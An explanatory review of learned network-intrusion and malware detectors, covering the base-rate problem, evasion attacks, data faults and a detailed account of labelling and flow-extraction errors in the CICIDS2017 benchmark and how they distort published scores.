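# Evasion, data quality and false positives in learned detectors of network intrusions and malware

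## How learned detectors work, fail and are measured

Intrusion detection aims to identify an attack in progress, and malware detection aims to identify a harmful program before it does damage. Researchers have been automating intrusion detection since about 1980. For much of that time the standard tool was the signature, a pattern that an analyst writes after studying a known attack. Signatures work well against the attacks they describe but poorly against new ones. A learned detector scores files or network traffic as malicious by rules that a training program has worked out from examples. Detectors that score traffic are part of a network intrusion detection system (NIDS), which monitors a network for attacks.

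Learned detectors can fail when attackers disguise their activity, when the training examples are wrong or out of date, and when false alarms take more time to review than analysts have. These problems make one another worse. A team with too many false alarms can make its detector less sensitive, but that makes evasion easier, and raising the sensitivity again brings the false alarms back. Bad data can hide a weakness to evasion or a high false alarm rate until the detector is in use.

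### From a file or a connection to an alarm

DREBIN, an Android malware detector that researchers often use as a test subject, works roughly as follows. A program called a feature extractor reads an app and records which permissions it asks for, which system functions it calls and which web addresses appear in it. Because a statistical model works on numbers, the extractor stores this record as a long row of ones and zeros, with one position for each possible item. DREBIN's model is linear, so it gives each item a weight and scores the app by adding up the weights of the items it contains. Items that pointed to malware in the training data raise the score, and items typical of harmless apps lower it. If the score is above a set threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

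*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives a notation for this path, and *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same one. The app is an object $z$ in the problem space, the space of real files or packets. A feature mapping $\varphi$ converts it into a vector $x = \varphi(z)$ in the feature space, where the model operates. A detector that classifies inputs as either malicious or harmless then computes a score $s(x)$ and raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold $t$.

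*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical installation, in which the router at the edge of an organisation's network forwards incoming traffic to the network intrusion detection system (NIDS). Early systems read the contents of each packet. That takes a lot of computing power and fails when the traffic is encrypted, so many newer systems work on flows. A flow is a summary record of one connection, with details such as how long it lasted and how many packets and bytes went each way. The model scores the record, and if the score is above the threshold, an alert appears on a console that only the security staff can read. When the NIDS comes from an outside vendor, even the organisation that bought it may know little about the model inside.

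Both conversions discard information, so many different connections produce the same flow record, and many different apps produce the same row of ones and zeros. This makes detection practical, but a harmful object and a harmless one with identical features must get identical scores, however good the model is.

### Unusual is not the same as malicious

One of the two broad ways to train a detector is to use labelled examples of both malicious and harmless inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how an organisation can do this for a network, using its own everyday traffic as the harmless examples and getting the malicious ones from outside feeds or by generating them. A detector trained this way does best on attacks that resemble those in its training set.

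An anomaly detector needs only examples of normal behaviour. It builds a profile of that behaviour and flags whatever departs from it, so in principle it can catch an attack nobody has seen before. Axelsson noted this advantage in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), but also noted that a patient attacker can gradually train the detector to treat hostile activity as normal.

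Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, made the more basic objection that anomaly detection suits machine learning badly, and argued that this was why so few organisations used it after many years of research. Learning methods are good at matching new things to things already in the training data. A spam filter, for example, learns from thousands of spam messages and thousands of ordinary ones, and only has to place a new message in one of those groups. An anomaly detector has only examples of harmless activity, so its designers have to assume that the training data cover everything harmless before they can treat anything unfamiliar as an attack. That assumption is the closed world of the title.

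Unusual activity on a real network can be harmless, as when somebody installs new software, a team moves its backups to a different hour, or a faulty printer floods the office with traffic. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and reads files at an ordinary pace may not look unusual. Sommer and Paxson also pointed to the consequences of errors. A bookshop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do far more damage. They used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between flagging odd activity, which an anomaly detector does, and explaining what it means, which the operator needs. Training on labelled attacks supplies the attack examples that anomaly detectors lack, but it does little about the consequences of errors or the variety of real traffic.

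### Counting right and wrong answers

An input is either malicious or harmless, and the detector either raises an alarm or doesn't, which gives four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an alarm on a malicious input, and a false positive (FP) is an alarm on a harmless one. A false negative (FN), or miss, is a malicious input that raises no alarm, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless input that raises none. The common measures are ratios of these counts.

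| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | share of malicious inputs that the detector flags |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | share of harmless inputs that the detector flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of alarms that are real |
| False-alarm share | FP / (TP + FP) | share of alarms that are false; one minus precision |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | a combined figure, low if either part is low |
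| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all inputs | share of all inputs that are malicious |

Studies of disguised attacks often also report robust accuracy, which is the detector's recall on disguised malicious inputs, or the share of them it still catches.

The phrase "false alarm rate" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Axelsson defines it as the FPR, but when he discusses how many bad alarms an operator will tolerate, he uses it for the false-alarm share, which is false alarms divided by all alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) also uses it for the false-alarm share. The favourable condition in that experiment was a rate of 50%, which would make a detector worthless if it were the FPR.

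All of these measures except the base rate depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more malicious inputs but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite. At one extreme the detector flags everything, with perfect recall and an FPR of 100%, and at the other it flags nothing. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR for every threshold in between. It shows the available trade-offs, but the people running the detector still have to choose one. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn against using the test data to choose the threshold, as researchers sometimes do. Real traffic is so varied that a threshold that worked well in the experiment may behave quite differently in the field.

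### The base-rate argument

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events in a day, 10 of which are attacks, and a detector has a recall of 99% and an FPR of 0.1%. On average, it will flag 9.9 of the 10 attacks and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless events. Analysts will get about 1,010 alarms, of which roughly 10 are real, so the detector's precision is about 1%. Its accuracy, meaning the share of all its answers that are right, is 99.9%, which is lower than the 99.999% of a detector that never raises an alarm.

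The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. With base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Half the alarms are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal. Since $\pi$ is tiny, $1-\pi$ is close to 1, and the condition becomes $f \approx r\pi$. In the example that is 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 0.001%. So when recall is high, the FPR has to be roughly as small as the base rate for even half the alarms to be real.

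The obvious way to achieve this is to raise the threshold. The table below shows the same day at three thresholds. The recall figures in the second and third rows are invented to illustrate how recall falls as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Recall | FPR | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.02 |
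| Middle | 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8% | 0.15 |
| High | 70% | 0.001% | 7 | 3 | 10 | 41% | 0.52 |

Axelsson, who brought this argument to intrusion detection, used slightly different numbers. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that logged 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each touching about 10 records, so 20 of the million records were hostile. With perfect recall and an FPR of 0.001%, 66% of the alarms are real. Lowering recall to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but raising the FPR to 0.1% reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector much more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

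He then set a target of 70% recall at an FPR of 1 in 100,000 and compared it with published test results. Several systems had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, and the anomaly detectors did worst. Some of the other systems came close to the target. Those tests date from the 1990s and partly used simulated traffic, so they are weak evidence about current products. The algebra still holds, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still lists the need for very low rates of both false positives and false negatives as a particular difficulty of anomaly detection.

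The inputs to the formula are the weaker part of the argument. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective. He based his view that operators lose faith in an alarm system once half its alarms are false on research on power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments on security staff. He also pointed out that the choice of unit matters. A detector can score single packets, flows or whole login sessions. The same nominal FPR produces very different numbers of alarms in each case, so it means little without the number of units scored per day.

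The formula also explains why detectors can look much better on benchmarks than in real use. On a test set that is half malicious, the same detector from the first row of the table would have a precision of 99.9%. Arp and colleagues give a milder example, with one malicious input for every hundred harmless ones, 99% recall and a 1% FPR. The ROC curve looks excellent because neither of its axes depends on the base rate, yet there are 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. They recommend reporting precision and recall for rare events, but add that precision is also misleading if the test set has a higher proportion of malware than a real user would meet.

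### Evasion

In an evasion attack, an attacker changes a malicious input so that the detector classifies it as benign even though it still does harm. One harmful input on the benign side of the learned decision boundary is enough for the attacker, so the defender needs a detector that scores every harmful input correctly, including kinds absent from the training data.

The linear detector described earlier shows why such inputs exist. Its score is a sum of feature weights, and features typical of harmless apps have negative weights. If an attacker adds enough of those features to a malicious app, its score can fall below the threshold while its harmful part stays unchanged. More complicated models also rely on patterns that correlated with harm in the training examples, and an attacker can often change those patterns without removing the harm. When a team raises the threshold to give its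 analysts fewer false alarms, it also makes evasion easier, because the score has less far to fall. Standard recall figures don't reflect this because they are measured on undisguised attacks.

In feature space, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$, within some limits, such that $s(x+\delta)$ drops below the threshold. In problem space, the attacker has to submit a real file or send real packets, and there is no general way to turn a desired set of feature values into a working program that has them. Apruzzese and colleagues give flow duration as an example. Making a connection look longer in feature space only requires entering a larger number, but in problem space the attacker has to change how the malware communicates so that the recorded connection lasts longer. Other features may change as a result.

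Pierazzi and colleagues sort the limits on changing real objects into four groups. The attacker must be able to make the change; it may be possible to add things to a program but not to remove them. The harmful behaviour must survive the change. The object should look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also withstand ordinary processing unrelated to machine learning, such as a tool that strips unused code out of a program. Network data have additional validity rules. For instance, a TCP packet can't exceed 64 kilobytes, and some flow collectors cap the duration of a flow. If an experiment exceeds either limit, any evasion it reports relies on traffic that could not exist.

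Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that if no permitted change to the features gets past the detector, no permitted change to the object will. The converse needs a strong extra condition, for example that the attacker can alter every feature separately and by any amount. Real software seldom allows that, because code added to change one feature usually brings in others, which they call side-effect features. A detector that fails in feature space therefore may or may not be vulnerable to real attacks. Even under these constraints, their automatic attack produced Android malware that evaded DREBIN in minutes per app.

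How much the attacker knows also matters. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to submit inputs and observe the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. An attacker who lacks the real model can train a substitute, find inputs that evade it, and try them on the real one. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries.

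Researchers disagree about which of these attackers to plan for. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that much of the literature on network detectors assumes far too strong an attacker. Someone who can read the model inside a NIDS has already broken into one of the best-protected machines on the network and doesn't need to disguise traffic subtly. Submitting test inputs is also hard, because each attempt creates suspicious traffic that other defences may notice, and the resulting alert goes to a console the attacker can't see. The attacker they consider realistic changes real traffic, guesses some of the model's features from general expertise, and gets no feedback.

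Arp and colleagues recommend white-box tests where possible, on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. These positions can be reconciled, since a white-box test is meant to probe the worst case rather than predict what attackers will do. However, Bostani and colleagues consider it a common mistake in evaluating malware detectors to assume that perfect-knowledge attacks are always the worst case.

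The argument about feedback applies less well to files, because anyone who can buy a malware scanner can run it themselves and see its verdicts as often as they like. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could do something similar with a commercial NIDS, but the attacker would also have to imitate the target's network.

Attackers' actual methods are less well documented than the attacks researchers have shown to be possible. NIST describes one case from a related field, involving a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in academic papers. The sample is small and comes from a different kind of detector, but it is consistent with attackers who have partial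 knowledge and simple tools.

### How the data go wrong

Labels are the first thing to check. Researchers rarely have the means to examine every file by hand, so they take labels from other sources, often VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus products. The products disagree, and their verdicts change over time. Wrong labels are called label noise. Label noise in the training data causes the model to learn wrong classifications. In the test data, it distorts the measured error rates, and can make the results useless when the false positive rate (FPR) is very low. Suppose a detector with a true FPR of 0.001% is tested on 1,000,000 files labelled harmless, of which 1,000 are really malware. If the detector correctly flags all of those, the testers will count about 1,010 false positives and report an FPR of 0.1%, a hundred times too high. Arp and colleagues warn against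 dropping the doubtful files, because that makes the test easier than reality.

Feature extraction can also introduce errors. If the program that turns packets into flows splits one connection into two, or gets the direction of the traffic wrong, the features describe events that never happened, and a correct label does not fix them. An attacker may also be able to evade detection by hiding content in a part of a file that the extractor misreads.

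Detectors can also learn artefacts of data collection, which are traces of where the data came from that happen to separate malicious from harmless examples. Large collections of Android apps tend to draw their harmless apps from Google's store and much of their malware from Chinese app markets. Arp and colleagues trained detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store, first with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets and then with 1,000 malicious apps from Google's store. DREBIN's recall was 96.4% with the mixed sources and 84.6% with the single source. A second detector's recall fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. DREBIN's accuracy only fell from 99.4% to 98.0%, so anyone looking at accuracy alone would have missed the problem. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, which shows that the detector had partly learned to tell app stores apart.

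An artefact like that makes the test score unreliable. It also gives attackers a feature they can imitate without impairing the malware, and it can raise false alarms on harmless apps from a shop associated with malware. Researchers can expose artefacts with a cross-dataset test, training on data from one source and testing on data from another.

Concept drift is the remaining fault. Software and traffic change, so a training set that was accurate when collected gradually stops representing the detector's inputs. Splitting a dataset at random hides this, because the detector can train on examples from 2018 and be tested on examples from 2016, which raises its score by giving it information from the future. Arp and colleagues call this temporal snooping. The base rate also changes when attackers become more or less active, and this changes precision even if the detector treats each file as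 before.

Such faults were common even in good research. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from the preceding decade of leading security conferences for ten pitfalls. Every paper had at least three. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and some form of snooping affected 73%. Whether a pitfall is "partly present" is a matter of judgement, but two reviewers assessed each paper independently and agreed well. The 49 original authors who replied to the team accepted 63% of the specific findings on average. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) tells researchers to read the list of pitfalls before they design an experiment.

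### What happens to an alarm

In a larger organisation, alarms go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that decides which of them to act on. An analyst first triages each alarm by looking at it and what is known about the machine and the user, then dismisses it or passes it on for investigation. Analysts also adjust the tools, work out what normal behaviour looks like on their network and filter out noise. All this work leaves them less time to look for attacks that raised no alarm.

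Analysts distinguish two kinds of alarm that a benchmark would count together as false positives. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports this distinction from a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21, the latter from seven SOCs. A false alarm has no real security event behind it, while a benign trigger correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate business explanation. The paper's example of a benign trigger is a warning about a vulnerable version of Java on a machine that needs that version to run an old system. The organisation knows about the risk and has accepted it. According to the interviews, most supposed false positives were benign triggers.

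Failed attacks also need to be treated separately. Earlier researchers called an alarm about a real but unsuccessful attack an "irrelevant positive". Alahmadi and colleagues object that someone hostile still caused the alarm, so it doesn't belong with the benign triggers. An analyst may still close it quickly.

These distinctions mean that a detector's precision can differ between the laboratory and the SOC even if it performs identically in both. A benchmark counts an alarm on a failed attack as correct, while an analyst may see nothing to do. Whether it counts a benign trigger as correct depends on who wrote the labels. This is harder to settle for anomaly detectors, because they have no written rule for an alarm to match. An anomaly detector that flags an unusual night-time backup has worked as designed, but the analyst still has to find out that it was a backup. Better training data can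 reduce false alarms, but recognising benign triggers mostly requires facts about the organisation that aren't in the file or the traffic, such as which old system still depends on which version of Java.

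## CICIDS2017: a network benchmark with wrong labels and broken flows

CICIDS2017 is a public dataset of labelled network traffic that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, at the University of New Brunswick, recorded in July 2017. Researchers use it to train network detectors and compare their scores. In *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023) counted more than 2,300 citations of the paper that introduced it and noted that detectors tested on such datasets typically score close to 100%. Most users trusted the data without checking it until 2021, when researchers began comparing the flow records with the packets they were built from. They found that many records described fragments of connections and many labels were wrong.

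### What it replaced and how the institute made it

Organisations seldom release real traffic because it exposes private information, so most public benchmarks come from simulated networks. The early ones come from evaluations that DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised in 1998 and 1999. KDD Cup 99, a table of connection records from that work, was one of the first widely used public benchmarks, and critics have been documenting its faults since 2000. NSL-KDD, a cleaned version that other researchers released in 2009, removed redundant records and balanced easy and difficult examples better, but did not fix every fault. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) left both datasets out of their audit of network benchmarks, *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, because both derive from DARPA data long known to be faulty. Catillo and colleagues still found significant use of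 both in 2023.

The institute designed CICIDS2017 to meet a published list of criteria for a good benchmark, including realistic traffic, varied attacks and correct labels. It set up four attacking machines and ten victims. Software agents modelled on the behaviour of real people produced the harmless traffic. The institute chose common attack types from a 2016 report by the security company McAfee, including password guessing, attacks on websites, denial of service (overloading a server so that nobody else can use it) and port scans (probing a machine for open services). Automated tools carried out most of the attacks.

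The institute recorded every packet for five days, with no attacks on the first. A program called CICFlowMeter turned the packets into 2,830,743 flows, each with about 80 features. The institute labelled flows by address and time, so a flow between an attacker and a victim during an attack got that attack's label. About 80% of the flows are labelled harmless, and the rest fall into 14 attack classes. The institute published both the packets and the tables of flows. Most researchers use only the tables, but the packets let others check and redo the work.

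### Broken flows

Most of the traffic runs over TCP, where a connection ends only after each side has sent a packet marked FIN to signal that it has nothing more to send. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen found in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021) that CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN. The leftover packets, usually two, then became a separate flow with the label of the original connection. These "TCP appendices" made up 25.9% of the dataset and as much as half of some attack classes. An appendix from a password-guessing attack contains no password guess, only closing packets that look much the same in harmless traffic.

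CICFlowMeter also ignored RST, a packet that ends a connection abruptly, so later traffic between the same two programs could be added to a flow that should already have been closed. After an appendix reached the tool's 120-second time limit, the next flow sometimes had its source and destination swapped. Because the labels depended on direction, some attacks were labelled harmless.

In 2022, Rosay, Cheval and colleagues reported in *Network Intrusion Detection* that the published tables contained 34 miscalculated features and four that duplicated others. The version of CICFlowMeter that produced those tables is no longer available, so nobody can regenerate them exactly. A later version, whose code the team could read, still miscalculated 23 features. For example, it counted the first packet of each flow twice when calculating packet lengths, and it swapped the counts of some TCP flags. It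 also misidentified protocols. Some packets that machines use to find each other on a local network, which don't have IP addresses in the usual place, appeared in the tables as traffic between the invented addresses 8.0.6.4 and 8.6.0.1.

The packet recordings already contained errors before CICFlowMeter processed them. Another team, whose corrected dataset is known as CRiSIS-2022, found duplicated and misordered packets in them. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024) reports that, on each day of recording, between 3.6% and 6.1% of packets were duplicates and fewer than 0.1% were out of order. Duplicates inflate a flow's packet and byte counts, which many detectors rely on.

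### Wrong labels and attacks that did nothing

Labelling by address and time treats everything an attacking machine sends during an attack as an attack. Engelen and colleagues found that many of these flows carried no data from the attacker. The botnet's controlling machine had rejected two out of three connections from infected computers. In some of the denial-of-service attacks, the server had already stopped responding, so later connections failed. The team gave such flows a new label, "attempted", and counted them as harmless in its experiments, which reduced the web password-guessing class from 1,365 flows to 151. The relabelling and the connection repairs together affected more than 20% of the original traffic records.

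It is debatable whether an empty connection from an attacker is harmless. Engelen and colleagues defend treating it as harmless only for detectors that judge each flow in isolation, which lack the information to link a failed connection to a larger attack. Rosay and colleagues, who built a corrected version of the dataset, LYCOS-IDS2017, kept 1,360 flows in the same class. Flood and colleagues accept that an analyst might well want an alarm about failed attempts, but say the labels should identify them as failures.

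Some attack traffic was also labelled harmless. On Thursday afternoon the institute staged an infiltration, in which a victim downloaded a malicious file and the attacker then scanned the network for open services. The original tables label 36 flows as infiltration and the scan as harmless traffic. Rosay and colleagues noticed the pattern, but without the institute's labelling program they couldn't be sure which flows belonged to the scan, so they dropped the whole afternoon. The CRiSIS-2022 version labels 64,185 of Thursday's flows as a port scan. Engelen's earlier corrected version labelled them harmless, and they make up about 18% of its harmless flows for that day, based on Pekar and Jozsa's counts.

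Some of the staged attacks were also poor examples of what their labels describe. DoS Hulk is the largest attack class in the original tables, with about 230,000 flows. The tool was supposed to tie up a web server by keeping connections open, but Engelen and colleagues found that this version sent requests to close them, which made the attack ineffective. Flood and colleagues found that all the denial-of-service attacks targeted the same web page, so the server returned almost exactly the same amount of data in 97% of the flows. A detector can recognise that amount without learning anything about denial of service.

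The institute's larger follow-up, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, has similar problems. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reported errors in the attacks, features, documentation and labels of both datasets, and they released rebuilt versions. Flood and colleagues found that the 2018 data labelled whole stages of an infiltration as harmless and included a password-guessing attack on a closed port, where no guess could succeed. Engelen co-wrote three of these papers, so they are not fully independent, but Rosay's team found the faulty connection endings separately. They also found traces of the same extractor errors in all five of the institute's datasets made with CICFlowMeter.

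### How label errors distort the false positive rate

Attacks mislabelled as harmless inflate the measured FPR of network detectors, just as mislabelled malware does for file detectors. If 500 of 100,000 flows marked harmless are really attacks, a perfect detector will flag all 500 and have a measured FPR of 0.5%.

The general relation is simple. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of "harmless" flows that are really attacks, $f$ the detector's true FPR, and $r$ its recall on the mislabelled attacks. Then

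$$\text{measured FPR} = (1-\varepsilon)f + \varepsilon r$$

The second term penalises a detector for catching hidden attacks. A worse detector that misses all 500 of them and wrongly flags 0.2% of the truly harmless flows has a measured FPR of about 0.2%, less than half the perfect detector's. Label errors can therefore rank a worse detector above a better one, as well as obscure the difference between them.

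In the much larger case of the Thursday port scan, 18% of the flows labelled harmless are really attacks, so a perfect detector would show an FPR of about 18%. Engelen's version has only 222 flows labelled as attacks that day, so the same detector's measured precision would be about 0.3%.

The published results are very different, because researchers usually train and test on random parts of the same data. A detector trained on Thursday's traffic learns from the wrong labels that this port scan is harmless, and letting the scan through then counts as correct in the test. When Pekar and Jozsa trained and tested a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on Engelen's Thursday data, it had a precision of 100% and an FPR of 0.00%. The better labels in CRiSIS-2022, which mark the scan as an attack, lowered precision to 97% and raised the FPR to 0.37%.

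Recall, by contrast, rose from 88% to 99.9%, but the attack class had grown from 222 assorted flows to 64,407, nearly all of them from the port scan. The 99.9% therefore mostly measures how easy the scan is to recognise.

### Scores before and after repair

Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest on the original and corrected data and reported results for each attack class. Overall accuracy was 0.99 on both, but the F1 scores of the smaller classes changed a great deal.

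| Attack class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS Hulk | 230,124 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 32 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
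| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The clearest result is for botnet traffic, where recall rose from 45% to 99%. Much of that gain probably comes from removing rejected connections from the class, which left a smaller and more uniform set of flows to detect. The model trained on the original data used RST packets as a sign of botnet traffic, so it had learned to recognise failed connections rather than botnet activity. The results for cross-site scripting, infiltration and SQL injection are weak evidence because there were so few flows to test on. Each test used a quarter of the corrected data, which included only three SQL injection flows.

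Fixing the connection endings alone, before relabelling the empty flows, lowered the botnet score from 0.60 to 0.53. Engelen and colleagues took such drops as evidence that the model had memorised the appendices, which differ between attack classes because of the attack tools. Appendices in the test set were then easier to classify than real attacks, which had raised the score before the fix.

A model's score on a class can stay high even when what the model has learned changes. Correcting the data removed about two thirds of the flows for Slowhttptest, a denial-of-service attack that sends its requests in slow fragments, but the F1 for this class stayed almost the same. On the corrected data, the model relied more on the time between packets, which a human analyst would also look at.

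Rosay and colleagues compared seven kinds of model on the original tables and on LYCOS-IDS2017. They made half of each test set malicious, so the precision they measured is a poor guide to precision on a real network, but the FPR doesn't depend on the proportion of malicious traffic.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | FPR, original | FPR, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.90% | 99.96% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
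| Decision tree | 99.88% | 99.92% | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 99.31% | 99.95% | 1.10% | 0.10% |
| Neural network | 99.10% | 99.72% | 1.58% | 0.12% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 97.72% | 99.83% | 4.15% | 0.08% |
| Linear support vector machine | 96.98% | 99.50% | 4.33% | 0.38% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 88.10% | 96.59% | 22.12% | 6.35% |

The random forest comes first and linear discriminant analysis last on both versions. On the corrected version, k-nearest neighbours overtakes the decision tree on accuracy, but only by about 66 flows out of 220,312, and the tree still has the lower FPR. Quadratic discriminant analysis, which separates classes with curved boundaries, changes more. On the original version, it gets about 3,000 fewer answers right than the neural network and raises 41,500 false alarms per million harmless flows, so someone choosing a model from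 those results would have ruled it out. On the corrected version, it gets about 240 more answers right than the neural network and raises 800 false alarms per million harmless flows.

Pekar and Jozsa found that the errors affected the random forest less. They tested it on five versions of the data, including two that they built with a different flow extractor, NFStream. The results differed most for Tuesday, when the only attacks were password guessing. Recall that day was 77% on the original data and at least 99.9% on every corrected version. For Wednesday and Friday, recall was above 99% on all five versions. They could not reproduce the large improvements that earlier teams had reported.

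The choice of features may explain part of the disagreement. Engelen's random forest had a recall of 98% or more on the same password-guessing attacks in the original data. It distinguished the appendices of different attacks mainly by four features. Pekar and Jozsa kept only features that both extractors produce, which excluded three of those four. Without those three, their model may have missed appendices that Engelen's had memorised.

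Pekar and Jozsa don't conclude that the errors are harmless. A random forest can find a pattern in almost any consistent set of records, even badly measured ones, so a high score is poor evidence that the data are sound. In the journal version of their paper, the results of naive Bayes, a simpler model that treats every feature as independent, varied widely between versions of the dataset. In some cases it caught nearly every attack but raised many false alarms.

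### Whether a flawed benchmark still ranks detectors fairly

A benchmark with unreliable scores could still be useful if it ranked detectors correctly. Rosay's results support this for the best and worst detectors, and so do those of Pekar and Jozsa, whose random forest generally beat a single decision tree and naive Bayes on every version of the dataset. But these comparisons are between quite different models, while research papers usually claim that a new design beats the best existing one by a fraction of a percentage point. The middle of Rosay's table shows that repairing the data can change results by more than that.

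Parts of CICIDS2017 are also too easy to rank detectors well. Flood and colleagues tested LUCID, a neural network that detects denial-of-service attacks using ten features from each of the first ten packets of a flow. They compared it with a random forest that used only three features: the flow's duration and two totals of the data sent. Both had an accuracy of 99.7%, and the random forest's FPR was slightly lower, at 0.40% against 0.47%. Most of the errors were on failed connections, and the random forest made no errors once the team removed those connections. LUCID may still be the better detector on a real network, but this dataset can't show whether it is.

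The problem extends well beyond denial of service. Flood and colleagues trained random forests on one feature at a time and recorded the best result for each attack class. In CICIDS2017, a single feature was enough to reach an F1 of at least 0.96 for nine of the twelve classes they could measure. Many of these features had little to do with how the attacks work.

Their experiment with CADE gives the strongest evidence that data errors can completely change a verdict. CADE detects concept drift, which here means attacks of a kind absent from the training data. Its designers trained it on harmless traffic and two attack classes from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then tested whether it recognised a third class as new. They had left the time of each flow among the features, which reveals attacks because each took place in a short period. Flood and colleagues repeated the test on the original and corrected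 data, with and without the time feature.

| Unseen attack | Original, with time | Corrected, with time | Original, without time | Corrected, without time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Flood and colleagues describe performance as severely degraded in every setup except the original. Their F1 scores support this for SSH password guessing, but on the corrected data CADE still detects the other two attacks almost perfectly. The infiltration results are more troubling. A careful researcher who removed the time but used the original labels would have concluded that CADE fails on infiltration, whereas with corrected labels they would have concluded that it works. Scores differed between setups by far more than the usual gap between competing methods, but the team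 tested only one method here, so the experiment doesn't show two detectors changing rank.

Flawed datasets also make comparisons of evasion attacks unreliable. Flood and colleagues examined AJSMA, a white-box method for disguising attack flows, on UNSW-NB15, a simulated benchmark from 2015. In that dataset, a few features unrelated to the attacks separate nearly all hostile traffic from harmless traffic. Giving those features harmless-looking values fooled every model the team tried, without requiring any knowledge of the model. AJSMA also succeeded every time against the model it was designed for, but only 79% of the time against other neural networks and 17% against decision trees. The simple method isn't necessarily better in general, and neither result demonstrates evasion with real packets, because both methods change feature values rather than the traffic itself. But researchers can't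 reliably compare evasion attacks, or test defences against them, on a dataset where such a crude change always works.

Robust accuracy measured on CICIDS2017 can have a similar problem. Engelen and colleagues note that researchers had begun using the institute's datasets in evasion studies, including studies of botnet detectors. If most of the "botnet" flows in such a study are rejected connections, the attacker is disguising traffic that did no harm, and the share the detector still catches is weak evidence of how well it would detect real botnets.

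### Which version researchers use

Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers from 2015 to 2023, mostly from leading security conferences, that relied on at least one of seven network benchmarks. Almost all used mislabelled or unclear data, and only two used a corrected version of CICIDS2017 or CSE-CIC-IDS2018, partly because many were published before the corrections. However, Flood and colleagues found very few signs that anyone had examined the original packets, which would have exposed some of the labelling errors even before the corrections were published.

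Information about the faults is now easier to find. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, lists four of the papers criticizing CICIDS2017 in its dataset catalogue, and warns in the entry on the 2018 dataset that the labelling method is not transparently documented. The University of Sannio regenerated its own denial-of-service datasets in 2022 with a repaired CICFlowMeter.

Researchers who want corrected data must choose among several versions, which differ even in when they end a flow. Engelen and colleagues followed the TCP standard and ended a flow only once both sides had finished. Pekar and Jozsa point out that commercial flow meters usually stop at the first FIN or RST, so a detector installed behind one would receive shorter flows. Their version that uses this rule has 7,963 password-guessing flows against file servers, about as many as the original and twice as many as Engelen's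 3,973. They also found a new fault in the repaired CICFlowMeter, which kept updating some flows after marking them as finished and produced records with more than 100 closing packets.

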